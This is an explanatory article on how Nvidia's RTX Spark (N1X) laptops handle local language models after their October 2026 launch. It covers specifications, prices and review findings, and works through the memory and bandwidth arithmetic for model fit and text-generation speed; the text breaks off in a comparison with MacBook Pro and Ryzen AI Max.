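# How well RTX Spark laptops run AI models, creative software and games: what reviews found after the October 2026 launch

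## The laptops, the chip and how reviewers tested them

RTX Spark is Nvidia's platform for Windows laptops and small desktop computers. Its N1X chip combines an Arm processor with a graphics processor from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the two share up to 128GB of memory. Nvidia markets the platform mainly for running AI models on the user's own computer, and also for creative software and games. The first laptops went on sale on 16 October 2026, starting at $2,599.

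Nvidia has made graphics processors for PCs for decades, but until now Windows machines that used them also needed a processor from Intel or AMD, Timm explains in *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test*, a review for the German site ComputerBase. The N1X handles both general processing and graphics. Nvidia developed it with MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that designs Arm chips.

### The chip

The full version has 20 processor cores, which Nvidia markets as Grace, and 6,144 graphics cores. Graphics cores are small arithmetic units that work in parallel, which suits both drawing images and running AI models. The chip also has Tensor cores, which do the matrix multiplications that make up most of an AI model's work.

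The design first appeared in 2025 as the GB10, the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small Linux desktop for AI developers with 20 Arm cores and 128GB of shared memory. Wccftech describes the GB10 as two pieces of silicon in one package, one holding the processor and memory system and the other the graphics cores, both made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC on its 3-nanometer process. The laptop chip is so similar that Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* calls it the GB10. The operating system has changed, and so has the amount of power available in the laptops.

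The shared pool, or unified memory, is these laptops' most unusual feature. A PC with a separate graphics card has main memory and the card's own memory, and an AI model runs at full speed only if it fits in the card's. That limit is tight, since Nvidia's RTX 5090 card has 32GB, and the 96GB RTX Pro 6000 costs more than $8,000 on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15*. An RTX Spark laptop can give its graphics processor a good part of 128GB, though never all of it. The graphics processor's share depends on the configuration and the workload, according to the small print of *Surface Laptop Ultra*, Microsoft's product page for its RTX Spark laptop. On the ASUS laptop, the owner sets the share with a slider in an app. At the recommended halfway setting, a 64GB machine showed 31.8GB as reserved, according to Quijano (2026), in *First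 look at the Asus ProArt P16 powered by Nvidia’s RTX Spark*.

There are two versions of the N1X. Nvidia gives these specifications:

| | Full version | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 20 | 18 |
| Graphics cores | 6,144 | 5,120 |
| Memory | up to 128GB | up to 64GB |
| Power in laptops | 45–80 W | 45–80 W |
| Power in desktops | 140 W | laptops only |

In September, a table in Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* (2026) listed a maximum of 32GB for the smaller version. Nvidia later gave the maximum as 64GB.

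Laptop makers can run the N1X at 45 watts or at 80, so two laptops with the same chip may differ in speed, and a desktop running it at 140 watts may well beat both. Mini PC results are therefore only a rough guide to laptop performance. The N1X has slightly more graphics units than the laptop version of Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5070 Ti, but Notebookcheck expected the N1X to run at lower clock speeds because it has much less power available.

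### Dates, prices and promises

Nvidia announced RTX Spark at Computex, the computer trade fair in Taipei, on 31 May 2026 US time (1 June in Taipei, the date on the press release). Microsoft (2026) presented its Surface Laptop Ultra the same day. According to TechRepublic's *Nvidia, Microsoft Launch RTX Spark PCs for AI Agents*, which cites CNBC, Nvidia plans more than 30 laptops and 10 desktops over time. Reviewers published the first benchmarks of finished machines on 15 October, and sales began the next day.

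The $2,599 model is the Surface Laptop Ultra with the smaller chip and 24GB of memory. Microsoft also offers the laptop with 32, 48, 64 or 128GB. TechSpot's *Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra starts at $2,600, running Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* gives its competitors' starting prices: around $3,000 for the Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n, $3,200 for the HP OmniBook Ultra 16, $3,300 for the MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+, $3,400 for the ASUS ProArt P16 and $3,800 for the Dell XPS 16. These prices are all higher than Windows Central suggested in September, when it thought the smaller chip would allow laptops closer to $2,000. Memory is part of the reason, because its price has risen across the industry, as Quijano notes, and these laptops are meant to offer a lot of it.

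In its launch release, Nvidia (2026) promised up to 1 petaflop of AI computing in the four-bit number format FP4. It said users could run language models of 120 billion parameters with a context of up to 1 million tokens, render 3D scenes larger than 90GB, edit 12K video and generate 4K video with AI. Big-budget games would run at 1440p and over 100 frames per second with ray tracing, a realistic but demanding way of computing light, and DLSS, Nvidia's technique for using AI to fill in part of the picture. Nvidia also said Adobe was rebuilding Photoshop and Premiere for the chip, which would make AI features, editing and effects up to twice as fast. The laptops would be as thin as 14 millimeters and as light as three pounds, with all-day battery life. TechSpot reported that Nvidia has also compared the chip's graphics performance to that of a laptop RTX 5070.

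### What it means to run a language model locally

A downloaded language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed afterwards. A "120B" model has 120 billion of them. Running a model locally means loading the file into the laptop's memory and doing the arithmetic on the laptop's chip. A service such as ChatGPT runs its models in a data center and sends back the text. With a local model, prompts and documents can stay on the machine, no internet connection is needed, and there is no charge per question. But a laptop has far less memory and computing power than a data center, so the models have to be smaller.

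A model's memory use depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits store each one. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a 30B model needs 60GB. Quantization stores the parameters in fewer bits, usually eight or four. At four bits, the same model needs about 15GB, plus a little overhead. It loses some accuracy from the rounding, and the amount varies with the model and the method.

Models read and write text in tokens. A token is often a whole word, though a long or rare word may take several. The context length is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can process at once. The model stores intermediate results for every token already in the context so that the chip doesn't have to compute them again. These stored results are called the KV cache, which takes up memory in addition to the weights and grows as a conversation or document gets longer.

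An answer comes about in two phases, and the difference between them explains much of what reviewers measured:

- **Prompt processing** (also "prefill") is the phase in which the model reads its input. All the input tokens are known from the start, so the chip can work on many of them at the same time, and each weight it fetches from memory serves for the whole batch. The limit is usually how fast the chip can calculate.
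- **Token generation** (also "decode") is the phase in which the model writes its answer. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to go through the weights again for every single token. It does little arithmetic per weight and spends most of its time waiting for memory. The limit here is usually memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

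The first phase determines how long the user waits for an answer to start, and the second determines how fast the text appears. Reviewers report both in tokens per second, but a machine can be fast in one phase and slow in the other, so a figure means little unless the reader knows which phase it measures. RTX Spark laptops use LPDDR5X, a low-power memory common in thin laptops, which is slower than the memory on a large graphics card.

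This is why a model's structure matters as well as its size. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into blocks called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. All the experts must stay in memory because the next token may need any of them, but the chip reads only the selected ones. Such a model needs as much memory as a dense model of the same total size but generates text much faster, which suits a computer whose memory is large but not especially fast.

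### Windows on an Arm processor

Most Windows software is written for x86, the instruction set used by Intel and AMD processors. Arm processors cannot execute x86 instructions, so Windows uses an emulator called Prism to translate them into Arm instructions while the program runs. This normally requires no action from the user, who may not notice it, but translation takes processor time. Programs that their developers have rebuilt for Arm run natively, without translation.

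Emulation does not cover everything, and Microsoft advises people who rely on specialized hardware drivers, plug-ins or older utilities to check that these work before they buy. Emulation also makes benchmarks harder to interpret, because a poor score may come from the translation rather than the chip. Nvidia lists Adobe, Blackmagic Design and Blender among more than 100 software companies that support the platform, so fewer programs should need emulation as native versions arrive.

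### Who tested what

Three laptops account for most of the reviews: the Surface Laptop Ultra, the ASUS ProArt P16 and the HP OmniBook Ultra 16.

Tom's Hardware attended a briefing on the platform in San Francisco the week before the launch and left with a top-end Surface that has 20 processor cores and 6,144 graphics cores. Zac Bowden also tested the top configuration of the Surface for Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week*. Both articles appeared on 15 October under an embargo, in which journalists get a product early and agree not to publish their findings until a set date. Bowden could publish benchmarks of the chip that day, but nothing about the laptop itself, including its battery life and heat. Until the full reviews, readers had only Microsoft's battery figures for the Surface, which were up to 15 hours of video or 12 hours of web browsing,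 measured on preproduction machines at moderate screen brightness.

The restriction seems to have applied to the Surface, not to RTX Spark laptops in general. Timm tested a ProArt P16, and ComputerBase published its chapters on power consumption, battery life and noise on the same day, 15 October. The American site HotHardware also published its verdict on the chip's battery life that day, which Chiappetta (2026) called "decent" in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*.

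The ProArt P16 was the most widely reviewed of the three. Expert Reviews published *Asus ProArt P16 (2026) review* (Bray, 2026) on launch day, and Engadget published *ASUS ProArt P16 review* (Hardawar, 2026) a week later. TechRadar's reviewer spent two weeks with the laptop, longer than most, before publishing *I tested the Asus ProArt P16 RTX Spark* (Russell, 2026). The most recent review, *Tested* (Evenden, 2026), appeared on the design site Creative Bloq on 6 December.

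Quijano, who writes for the market research firm Jon Peddie Research, gives the most exact description of the review laptop. Nvidia supplied it before the launch with the full chip, 64GB of memory and a 1TB drive, a configuration ASUS sells for $4,399.99. Quijano tested local AI, battery performance and 3D rendering. The rendering tests used a beta version of Blender 5.3, so those times could change with the finished program.

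HotHardware reviewed the HP. In *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review*, Killian (2026) gives the review unit's price as $6,229, nearly twice the $3,199 HP charges for the 32GB base model.

Most of the early tests were short. Tom's Guide's *I’ve been living with Nvidia’s RTX Spark for a week* covers one week of use, and TechRadar's *I've been testing Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* covers a little more than that. A week is long enough for benchmarks but too short to show much about how well the drivers and the emulator work over months. Price also limits how widely the results apply, because Tom's Hardware, Windows Central and Quijano all tested the full chip. The $2,599 Surface has two fewer processor cores, a sixth fewer graphics cores and 24GB of memory, so its buyers should not expect the same figures and cannot load the larger AI models at all.

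Reviewers usually compare RTX Spark with Apple's MacBook Pro and with machines that use AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips. The MacBook Pro also has an Arm processor and unified memory, and according to Windows Central it is the laptop Nvidia most wants to compete with, because so many AI developers have moved to it. Tom's Hardware's *Mystery reviewer 'finds' Nvidia RTX Spark prototype laptop* lists the Ryzen AI Max machines among the alternatives. These machines also share a large memory between processor and graphics, but they run x86 software without emulation.

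## Which language models fit in 128GB

A model runs at full speed only if its weights, its KV cache and the software's working memory all fit in the part of the memory that the graphics processor can use. Nvidia warns buyers that not every model will automatically fit on an RTX Spark laptop, because model size, quantization, context length and runtime overhead all affect how much memory is needed. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate the effect of the first three.

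### The weights

The weights take up this many bytes:

parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 120 billion parameters needs 240GB at 16 bits per parameter, 120GB at eight and 60GB at four. On a 128GB laptop, the eight-bit version would leave only 8GB for Windows, every open program and the KV cache, so in practice a 120B model has to run at about four bits.

Real files are a little larger than the formula suggests because most quantization formats divide the weights into small blocks and store a scaling factor with each block to limit rounding errors. MXFP4, the format OpenAI used for its open model gpt-oss-120b, has one 8-bit factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. Nvidia's NVFP4 has one for every 16 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits. Q4_K_M, a popular format for the free program llama.cpp, averages about 4.8 bits because it keeps some parts of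 the model at higher precision. For gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, the formula gives 62GB, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* puts its needs at about 60GB.

Microsoft has compressed its coding model MAI-Code-1.1-Flash to fewer than four bits per weight. The model takes 276GB at 16 bits, so it must have about 138 billion parameters. *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan, 2026) describes a 53GB version for RTX Spark, which works out at an average of roughly 3.1 bits per weight across formats of different precision. Vijayan cautions that a smaller file is no gain if the model's answers get worse, and that low-bit models need careful calibration to prevent this.

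The same arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on model size for the whole platform. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 235 billion parameters, would take 118GB at four bits, leaving too little of the 128GB for the operating system and the model's context. At three bits it would take 88GB and could probably run, with some loss of quality.

(Memory makers count in binary gigabytes, so a 128GB laptop really holds about 137 billion bytes, while model files usually come in decimal gigabytes. The difference is 7%, small enough to ignore in estimates like these.)

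### The KV cache

Language models relate each token to the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. In every layer of the network, attention computes two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, and the KV cache keeps both. With standard attention, the cache takes up this many bytes:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 accounts for the cache holding both a key and a value. Each layer has several sets of keys and values, called heads, and the head size is how many numbers a single key or value contains. Each number usually takes two bytes, but some programs can store it in one, which halves the cache's size.

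Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a dense open model, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. Each token therefore adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes to the cache, about a third of a megabyte. The table shows the total for the cache alone and then with the weights, which take about 42GB in Q4_K_M and 71GB at eight bits.

| Tokens in context | KV cache | Total with Q4_K_M weights | Total with 8-bit weights |
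|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 (about 6,000 words) | 2.7GB | 45GB | 73GB |
| 32,768 | 10.7GB | 53GB | 81GB |
| 131,072 (about 100,000 words) | 43GB | 85GB | 114GB |

The last row shows the longest context Llama 3.1 supports. At that length the cache is as large as the Q4_K_M weights, and the eight-bit version of the model plus its cache leaves 14GB of a 128GB laptop's memory for everything else. Each simultaneous conversation needs its own cache, so the caches for eight conversations of 8,192 tokens each would take about 21GB. This matters for AI agents, which often run several tasks in parallel.

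Many newer models need far less memory for the cache. In gpt-oss-120b, half of the 36 layers use only the last 128 tokens, so their part of the cache stops growing at that point. The other 18 layers, with 8 key-value heads of size 64, add 36,864 bytes per token, so a full context of 131,072 tokens takes up less than 5GB. At that length, gpt-oss-120b needs about 67GB in total, less than Llama 3.1 70B in Q4_K_M, even though gpt-oss-120b has many more parameters.

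A model can fit in memory and still fail to run because too little memory is left for its cache. *Local AI in GitHub Copilot* (El Bruno, 2026) describes an attempt to run MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a 52GB model, on four Nvidia Tesla T4 cards with 16GB each. The model fitted in their combined 64GB, but with the context set to its full 262,145 tokens, the program ran out of memory when it tried to set aside space for the cache. A shorter context got the model running. A 128GB RTX Spark laptop would have much more room to spare, but the same remedy applies to any model that only just fits.

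The runtime overhead is harder to calculate. The program that runs the model needs buffers for its intermediate results, which often take up a few gigabytes. Some set-ups also load a small second model that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check. This speeds up text generation but uses more memory.

### How much memory Windows leaves

How much of the 128GB a model can use under Windows depends on the graphics processor's share, which varies. The nearest measurement comes from a Linux desktop, a Dell with the related GB10 chip and 64GB of memory. The hardware site StorageReview found that 58.8GB was usable, with the system taking about 5GB, according to Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026). A Windows laptop with a browser and a code editor open will probably need more, and 8GB is a reasonable minimum to set aside.

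The split between the two processors can reduce the memory available to a model much more than Windows does. On a 128GB ASUS ProArt P16, setting the memory slider halfway, as recommended, would presumably give the graphics processor about 64GB. That is just enough for the weights of gpt-oss-120b, with almost nothing left for its cache. To run that model, an owner would probably need to give the graphics processor more memory, leaving less for ordinary programs.

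Other laptops may eventually get such a control from Windows. TechSpot's *Windows could soon let you control how your PC splits memory* reports that an experimental build of Windows 11 contains hidden signs of a setting for dividing unified memory between system and video use.

### Models that testers have loaded

Few memory figures have been published for finished RTX Spark machines, and the most useful one comes from Microsoft, which has an interest in the result. Vijayan's team ran the 53GB version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on an RTX Spark PC with an input of 120,000 tokens, enough for a good part of a software project. Microsoft wants this kind of model to do everyday work on these laptops. Nikoletich and Schaefer (2026) announced in *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* that the company's coding assistant would choose automatically between a model on the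 laptop and a larger one in the cloud.

Voltgrid News reports that StorageReview ran the dense model Qwen3.8 27B under Windows on two RTX Spark mini PCs, the ASUS ProArt GR1X and the MSI EdgeMesa N. This is little evidence of what fits in 128GB, because a 27B model in Q4_K_M takes only about 16GB and would also fit on many separate graphics cards.

The GB10 desktops have been out longer, and their owners have loaded larger models. LMSYS (2025), the group behind the model-serving program SGLang, compared six machines and found that only the DGX Spark and the 96GB RTX Pro 6000 had room for Llama 3.1 70B at eight bits. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews servers, loaded gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b into a GB10's memory at the same time. An agent could use this setup to send simple steps to the small model and hard ones to the large one. In a post for developers, Nvidia says the image generator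 FLUX 2, at 90GB, also fits on a DGX Spark.

| Model | Format | Weights | Machine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | Q4_K_M | about 16GB* | Two RTX Spark mini PCs | StorageReview, via Voltgrid News |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | mixed, about 3 bits* | 53GB | RTX Spark PC, 128GB | Vijayan (Microsoft) |
| gpt-oss-120b | MXFP4 | about 60GB | DGX Spark, 128GB | Tom's Hardware |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8-bit (FP8) | about 71GB* | DGX Spark, 128GB | LMSYS |
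| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together | MXFP4* | about 75GB* | GB10 desktop, 128GB | ServeTheHome |

\* Calculated or inferred from the model's specifications.

The GB10 results show which models fit on this chip design, but those machines run Linux. A Windows laptop with the same 128GB should be able to load the same models if the graphics processor gets a large enough share of the memory.

### What the cheaper versions can hold

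Most RTX Spark laptops have less than 128GB of memory, and those with 128GB cost much more. *首款RTX Spark电脑，开卖！可跑1200亿参数大模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the price of the 128GB Surface Laptop Ultra as $5,899.99. That is $3,300 more than the 24GB version, although the difference also pays for the full chip and a larger drive. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review* lists "extremely expensive" among the reasons to avoid the laptop.

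The next table estimates the largest model each version can hold at 4.5 bits per weight, with 4GB set aside for the KV cache and buffers. The middle column assumes the graphics processor gets half the memory. The right-hand column assumes it gets all but 8GB, which is optimistic and may be more than some laptops allow.

| Laptop memory | Largest model, half for graphics | Largest model, all but 8GB for graphics |
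|---|---|---|
| 24GB | 14B | 21B |
| 32GB | 21B | 36B |
| 48GB | 36B | 64B |
| 64GB | 50B | 92B |
| 128GB | 107B | 206B |

The 24GB Surface can run small models such as gpt-oss-20b, but with little memory to spare. A 27B model fits on a 32GB laptop if the graphics processor gets more than half of the memory, and fits easily on a 48GB one. Llama 3.1 70B in Q4_K_M needs a 64GB machine with a large share of the memory given to the graphics processor. Even 64GB is too little for gpt-oss-120b, because its weights alone take more than the 58.8GB that was usable on the Dell desktop. Laptops with the smaller N1X have at most 64GB, so running a 120B model at four bits requires the full chip as well as more memory.

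Models that fit in both 64GB and 128GB run no faster with the extra memory. According to Voltgrid News, StorageReview compared the two versions of the Dell and found that they tied until the smaller one ran out of its 58.8GB. *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026) supports this, describing Nvidia's own 64GB desktop, which starts at $4,999, as otherwise identical to the 128GB one. The result may not apply exactly to laptops, because the cheaper ones can also have a smaller chip. But a buyer who only plans to use models of around 30B parameters gains little from paying for 128GB, except room for long contexts and other programs.

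### A 120B model with a million tokens

Nvidia claims that RTX Spark can run 120B models with a context of up to 1 million tokens. Whether this is possible depends almost entirely on the size of the model's KV cache. At 4.5 bits per weight, a 120B model takes 67.5GB. If 8GB is reserved for Windows, about 52GB of the 128GB remains for the cache, or 52 kilobytes per token for a context of 1 million tokens.

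A model with standard attention, such as Llama 3.1 70B, needs 328 kilobytes of cache per token, more than six times what would fit. A million tokens would take 328GB before counting the weights. gpt-oss-120b needs only 37 kilobytes per token, which would fit, but OpenAI built it for contexts of at most 131,072 tokens, so it cannot be the model Nvidia has in mind.

Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Super is the most likely candidate for running a million tokens of context on a 128GB laptop. It has 120 billion parameters and supports a context of that length, and Nvidia has pointed developers to a working setup for it on the DGX Spark. Most of its layers don't use attention. Many of these use a design called Mamba, which keeps a fixed-size summary however long the text gets, so only the few attention layers add to the cache as the context grows. By calculation, a model like this can fit in 128GB with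 a million tokens of context.

The million-token claim is plausible, but only for the 128GB version running models with an unusually small cache. No reviewer appears to have tried it on an RTX Spark laptop, and Microsoft's test with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash used about an eighth as many tokens. Even when a million tokens fit in memory, the laptop still has to process them all before it can answer.

### Other computers with room for large models

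Laptops with separate graphics memory can fit only much smaller models in it. The laptop version of Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 24GB, enough for a model of about 35B parameters at four bits with a modest context. The laptop RTX 5070, which Nvidia has used as a comparison for the N1X's graphics performance, launched with only 8GB. Programs such as llama.cpp can keep the rest of a larger model in main memory and run that part on the CPU, but this generates text much more slowly.

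RTX Spark has no real advantage in capacity over Apple's laptops. Apple has sold MacBook Pros with up to 128GB of unified memory since 2023. By default, macOS lets the graphics processor use roughly three quarters of that, or 96GB, and a command raises the limit, so a 128GB MacBook Pro can also hold gpt-oss-120b. RTX Spark's advantage is CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that many AI tools depend on. Tom's Hardware, comparing the DGX Spark with Apple's Mac Studio desktop, called the lack of CUDA a deal-breaker for some buyers.

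*Asus ProArt GR1X joins a crowded RTX Spark field* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips also support up to 128GB, and that small desktops with AMD's newer Gorgon Halo chips already offer 192GB. A 192GB machine could run a 120B model at eight bits instead of four, leaving about 70GB for the model's cache and the operating system.

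## How fast the laptops write text

A model that fits in memory may still generate text too slowly to be useful. Memory bandwidth usually limits token generation, so dividing the bandwidth by the model's size gives an estimate of its top speed.

### The bandwidth limit

To produce a token, the chip works through the model layer by layer, multiplying its intermediate results by each layer's weights. The chip's caches are far too small to hold all the weights. Tom's Hardware lists 24MB of L2 cache for the GB10's graphics processor, plus a 16MB side cache that smooths out memory access, while a 27B model in Q4_K_M takes about 16GB. By the time the chip reaches the last layer, the first layer's weights are no longer in the cache, so the chip has to fetch them from memory again for the next token.

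There is little arithmetic to do in the meantime. Each weight needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a 27B model needs about 54 billion. The graphics processor could finish these long before the memory has delivered all the weights. This gives a simple upper limit:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

All of a dense model's weights are active, but only part of a mixture-of-experts model's.

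Quantization therefore makes a model faster as well as smaller. With a 27B model at 16 bits per weight, the laptop has to read 54GB for every token, more than three times as much as with Q4_K_M, so its top speed is less than a third as high.

The chip also has to read the KV cache for every token, so writing slows down as the context fills up. In the extreme case of Llama 3.1 70B with a full context, the cache is as large as the Q4_K_M weights, which halves the top speed. A speed measured with a short prompt can therefore be much higher than the speed a user gets at the end of a long document.

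### The N1X's memory bandwidth

The full version of the N1X can read 273.2 GB of data from memory per second, according to the entry *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X 6144-Core GPU Grafikkarte* in the specification database Notebookinfo. The entry also lists a 256-bit connection to LPDDR5X memory that runs at 8.5 gigabits per second on each line. These figures are consistent, since 256 bits are 32 bytes, and 32 bytes times about 8.53 billion transfers per second is 273 GB/s.

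Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gives the same figure for the GB10. This is unsurprising, since *Ab Oktober* lists the same core counts and type of memory for both chips.

The 600 GB/s figure in some coverage of RTX Spark is the speed of NVLink-C2C, the link between the chip's two pieces of silicon, not the speed of its memory. StorageReview's *ASUS Ascent GX10 Review*, about a desktop with the GB10, explains that this link carries communication between the processor and the graphics processor and lets both work on the same memory coherently, meaning that each can use the other's changes without copying data back and forth. This helps programs that use both processors. But a language model's weights start out in the memory chips, so they can't cross the link any faster than the memory delivers them.

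The formula gives a 16GB model a top speed of 37 tokens per second at 600 GB/s, but only 17 at 273 GB/s. Tests on machines with the N1X support the lower number.

The number of graphics cores matters less than memory bandwidth. The N1X has as many graphics cores as a desktop GeForce RTX 5070, but the desktop card's GDDR7 memory has a bandwidth of 672 GB/s. The card should therefore write text about two and a half times as fast with any model that fits in its 12GB. By the same reasoning, the smaller N1X, which has a sixth fewer graphics cores, should write nearly as fast as the full version if laptop makers give it equally fast memory.

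### A worked example: Qwen3.8 27B

Qwen3.8 27B is a dense model, so the N1X has to read all of its weights for each token it writes. The Q4_K_M version has 16GB of weights, which take 59 milliseconds to read at 273 GB/s, so the N1X can write at most 17 tokens per second with it.

StorageReview's tests with the server program of llama.cpp covered the two RTX Spark mini PCs and two other small desktops. Voltgrid News collected the results, in tokens per second:

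| Machine | Chip that runs the model | System | One request | Eight requests, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS ProArt GR1X | N1X | Windows 11, CUDA | 13.1 | 40.0 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N | N1X | Windows 11, CUDA | 13.0 | 39.8 |
| Dell Pro Precision, 64GB | GB10 | DGX OS 7 (Linux) | 11.0 | 35.3 |
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C | Intel Arc Pro B70 | Ubuntu Linux, SYCL | 19.8 | 35.4 |

With one request, the ASUS reached 77% of the theoretical limit. Some shortfall is normal because memory never delivers its full rated bandwidth, and the chip also has to read the KV cache and pauses briefly between the many small calculations that make up a token. At 13.1 tokens per second, the ASUS was reading about 210 GB of weights per second, which is plausible for memory rated at 273 GB/s but would be a poor result for memory rated at 600 GB/s.

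The Dell has nearly the same chip and was 16% slower. This doesn't show that Windows is faster than Linux, because the tests differed. StorageReview gave the Dell prompts of 8,192 tokens and had it write 1,024, but didn't state either length in its reviews of the ASUS and the MSI. If those prompts were shorter, the ASUS and the MSI had less cache to read.

Corsair's machine has a separate Intel graphics card with 608 GB/s of memory bandwidth, more than twice as much as the N1X, but it wrote text only 51% faster than the ASUS. It reached about half its theoretical limit of 38 tokens per second, and Intel's less mature software is a likely reason.

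Thirteen tokens per second is about ten words per second, which is faster than most people read and fine for a chat. It becomes tedious with models that write pages of reasoning before the answer. If such a model writes 5,000 tokens in total, it takes more than six minutes to finish.

### Why a 120B model can write faster

By the same formula, a much larger model can be faster if it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. The mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, because a router in each layer picks only 4 of 128 experts.

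The chip reads about 5GB of OpenAI's model per token, which limits it to 55 tokens per second, more than three times the limit for Qwen3.8 27B. OpenAI stored only the experts in the compact MXFP4 format, which uses 4.25 bits per parameter. Of the 5.1 billion active parameters, about 3.6 billion belong to experts and take up 1.9GB. The other 1.5 billion, in the attention and output layers, take up another 3.1GB at 16 bits each. Counting all 5.1 billion at 4.25 bits would give 2.7GB per token and a limit of 100 tokens per second, which is too high.

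Measurements on the DGX Spark support this. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025) reports 41 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120b in Ollama, a program for running models locally. That is 75% of the limit, almost the same share as the ASUS reached with Qwen3.8 27B.

The next table applies the formula to four models. The last column gives measured speeds, and the other figures are calculated for a short context.

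| Model | Size in memory | Read per token | Limit at 273 GB/s | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, MXFP4 | 14GB | 3.7GB | 74 | over 49 (DGX Spark) |
| gpt-oss-120b, MXFP4 | 65GB | 5GB | 55 | 14.5 and 41 (DGX Spark) |
| Qwen3.8 27B, Q4_K_M | 16GB | 16GB | 17 | 13.1 (RTX Spark mini PC) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Q4_K_M | 42GB | 42GB | 6.5 | |

The two very different results for gpt-oss-120b both come from Ollama on a DGX Spark. ServeTheHome got 14.48 tokens per second with what it called the untuned, out-of-the-box program, which it also used for the gpt-oss-20b result. The memory is equally fast in both cases, so settings or software versions probably account for most of the gap. Nvidia says its work with the developers of llama.cpp has since made mixture-of-experts models 35% faster on the DGX Spark on average. Early results for RTX Spark laptops could also go out of date quickly.

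A large memory makes this speed possible. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* also lists a PC with Nvidia's RTX 4080, a card with much faster memory than the GB10 but only 16GB of it. About 78% of gpt-oss-120b had to run on the PC's ordinary processor, and the speed dropped to 12.45 tokens per second.

Mixture-of-experts models are usually the better choice for a 128GB laptop. Llama 3.1 70B also fits in memory, but even under ideal conditions it could write no more than 6.5 tokens, or about five words, per second. Many developers put the number of active parameters in the model's name. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active.

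### Results from the laptops

Reviewers who tested RTX Spark laptops praised their local AI performance. Chiappetta lists "Leading AI Performance" among the chip's strengths, Killian calls the HP OmniBook's local AI performance excellent, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's Surface test describes the platform as impressive for local AI. But these verdicts cover AI as a whole, including image generation and prompt processing, which depend less on memory bandwidth than writing text does.

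TweakPC's *Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* (2026), a summary of the first German reviews, is more specific. It reports how the laptops compared with other chips in two labs' tests, though without speeds in tokens per second or the quantization of the models:

| Laptop and tester | Model | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS ProArt P16, ComputerBase | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, Qwen3 8B | llama-bench (build B11370), CUDA 13.4 | Level with a laptop RTX 4070 |
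| ASUS ProArt P16, ComputerBase | Qwen3 14B, Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B | llama-bench (build B11370), CUDA 13.4 | Ahead of graphics processors with 8GB |
| Surface Laptop Ultra, Hardwareluxx | Qwen3 8B | MLPerf Client 2.0, agent task | 57 seconds, against 215 on a Ryzen AI Max+ 395 |

Llama-bench, the benchmark program that comes with llama.cpp, measures prompt processing and token generation separately, but TweakPC gives a single verdict for both. The formula predicts a tie with the laptop RTX 4070 in token generation, because the RTX 4070's memory bandwidth is 256 GB/s, only 6% lower than the N1X's. ComputerBase's RTX 4070 also had a higher power limit but was no faster.

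The comparison changed with the larger models because they did not fit in 8GB of graphics memory. The GeForce laptops had to move part of each model to their slower main memory, while the ProArt kept the whole model in memory its graphics processor could use. TweakPC notes that comparing even larger models would be unfair, since a graphics card slows almost to a stop when its memory runs out. Still, a buyer who wants to run a 27B model on a laptop faces this choice. A GeForce laptop with 24GB of graphics memory, such as one with an RTX 5090, would avoid the problem and should be much faster.

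A laptop running at 80 watts would probably write 11 to 13 tokens per second with Qwen3.8 27B, a rough estimate based on the mini PC results. *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ mit Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* found that the only technical difference between the desktop and laptop versions of the full chip is the desktop version's higher power limit. Nvidia told ComputerBase that the extra power brings up to 15% more performance. If a laptop lost that full gain in token generation, it would write 11.4 tokens per second instead of the mini PC's 13.1. The loss may well be smaller, because the graphics processor spends most of its time waiting for memory. A laptop that its maker has limited to 45 watts could be slower.

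### Compared with a MacBook Pro and Ryzen AI Max

In Hardwareluxx's test, shown in the table, AMD's chip took almost four times as long as Nvidia's. Memory bandwidth can't explain the gap. The Ryzen AI Max+ 395 reads memory at 256 GB/s, so with the same model and equally good software it should write text almost as fast as the N1X.

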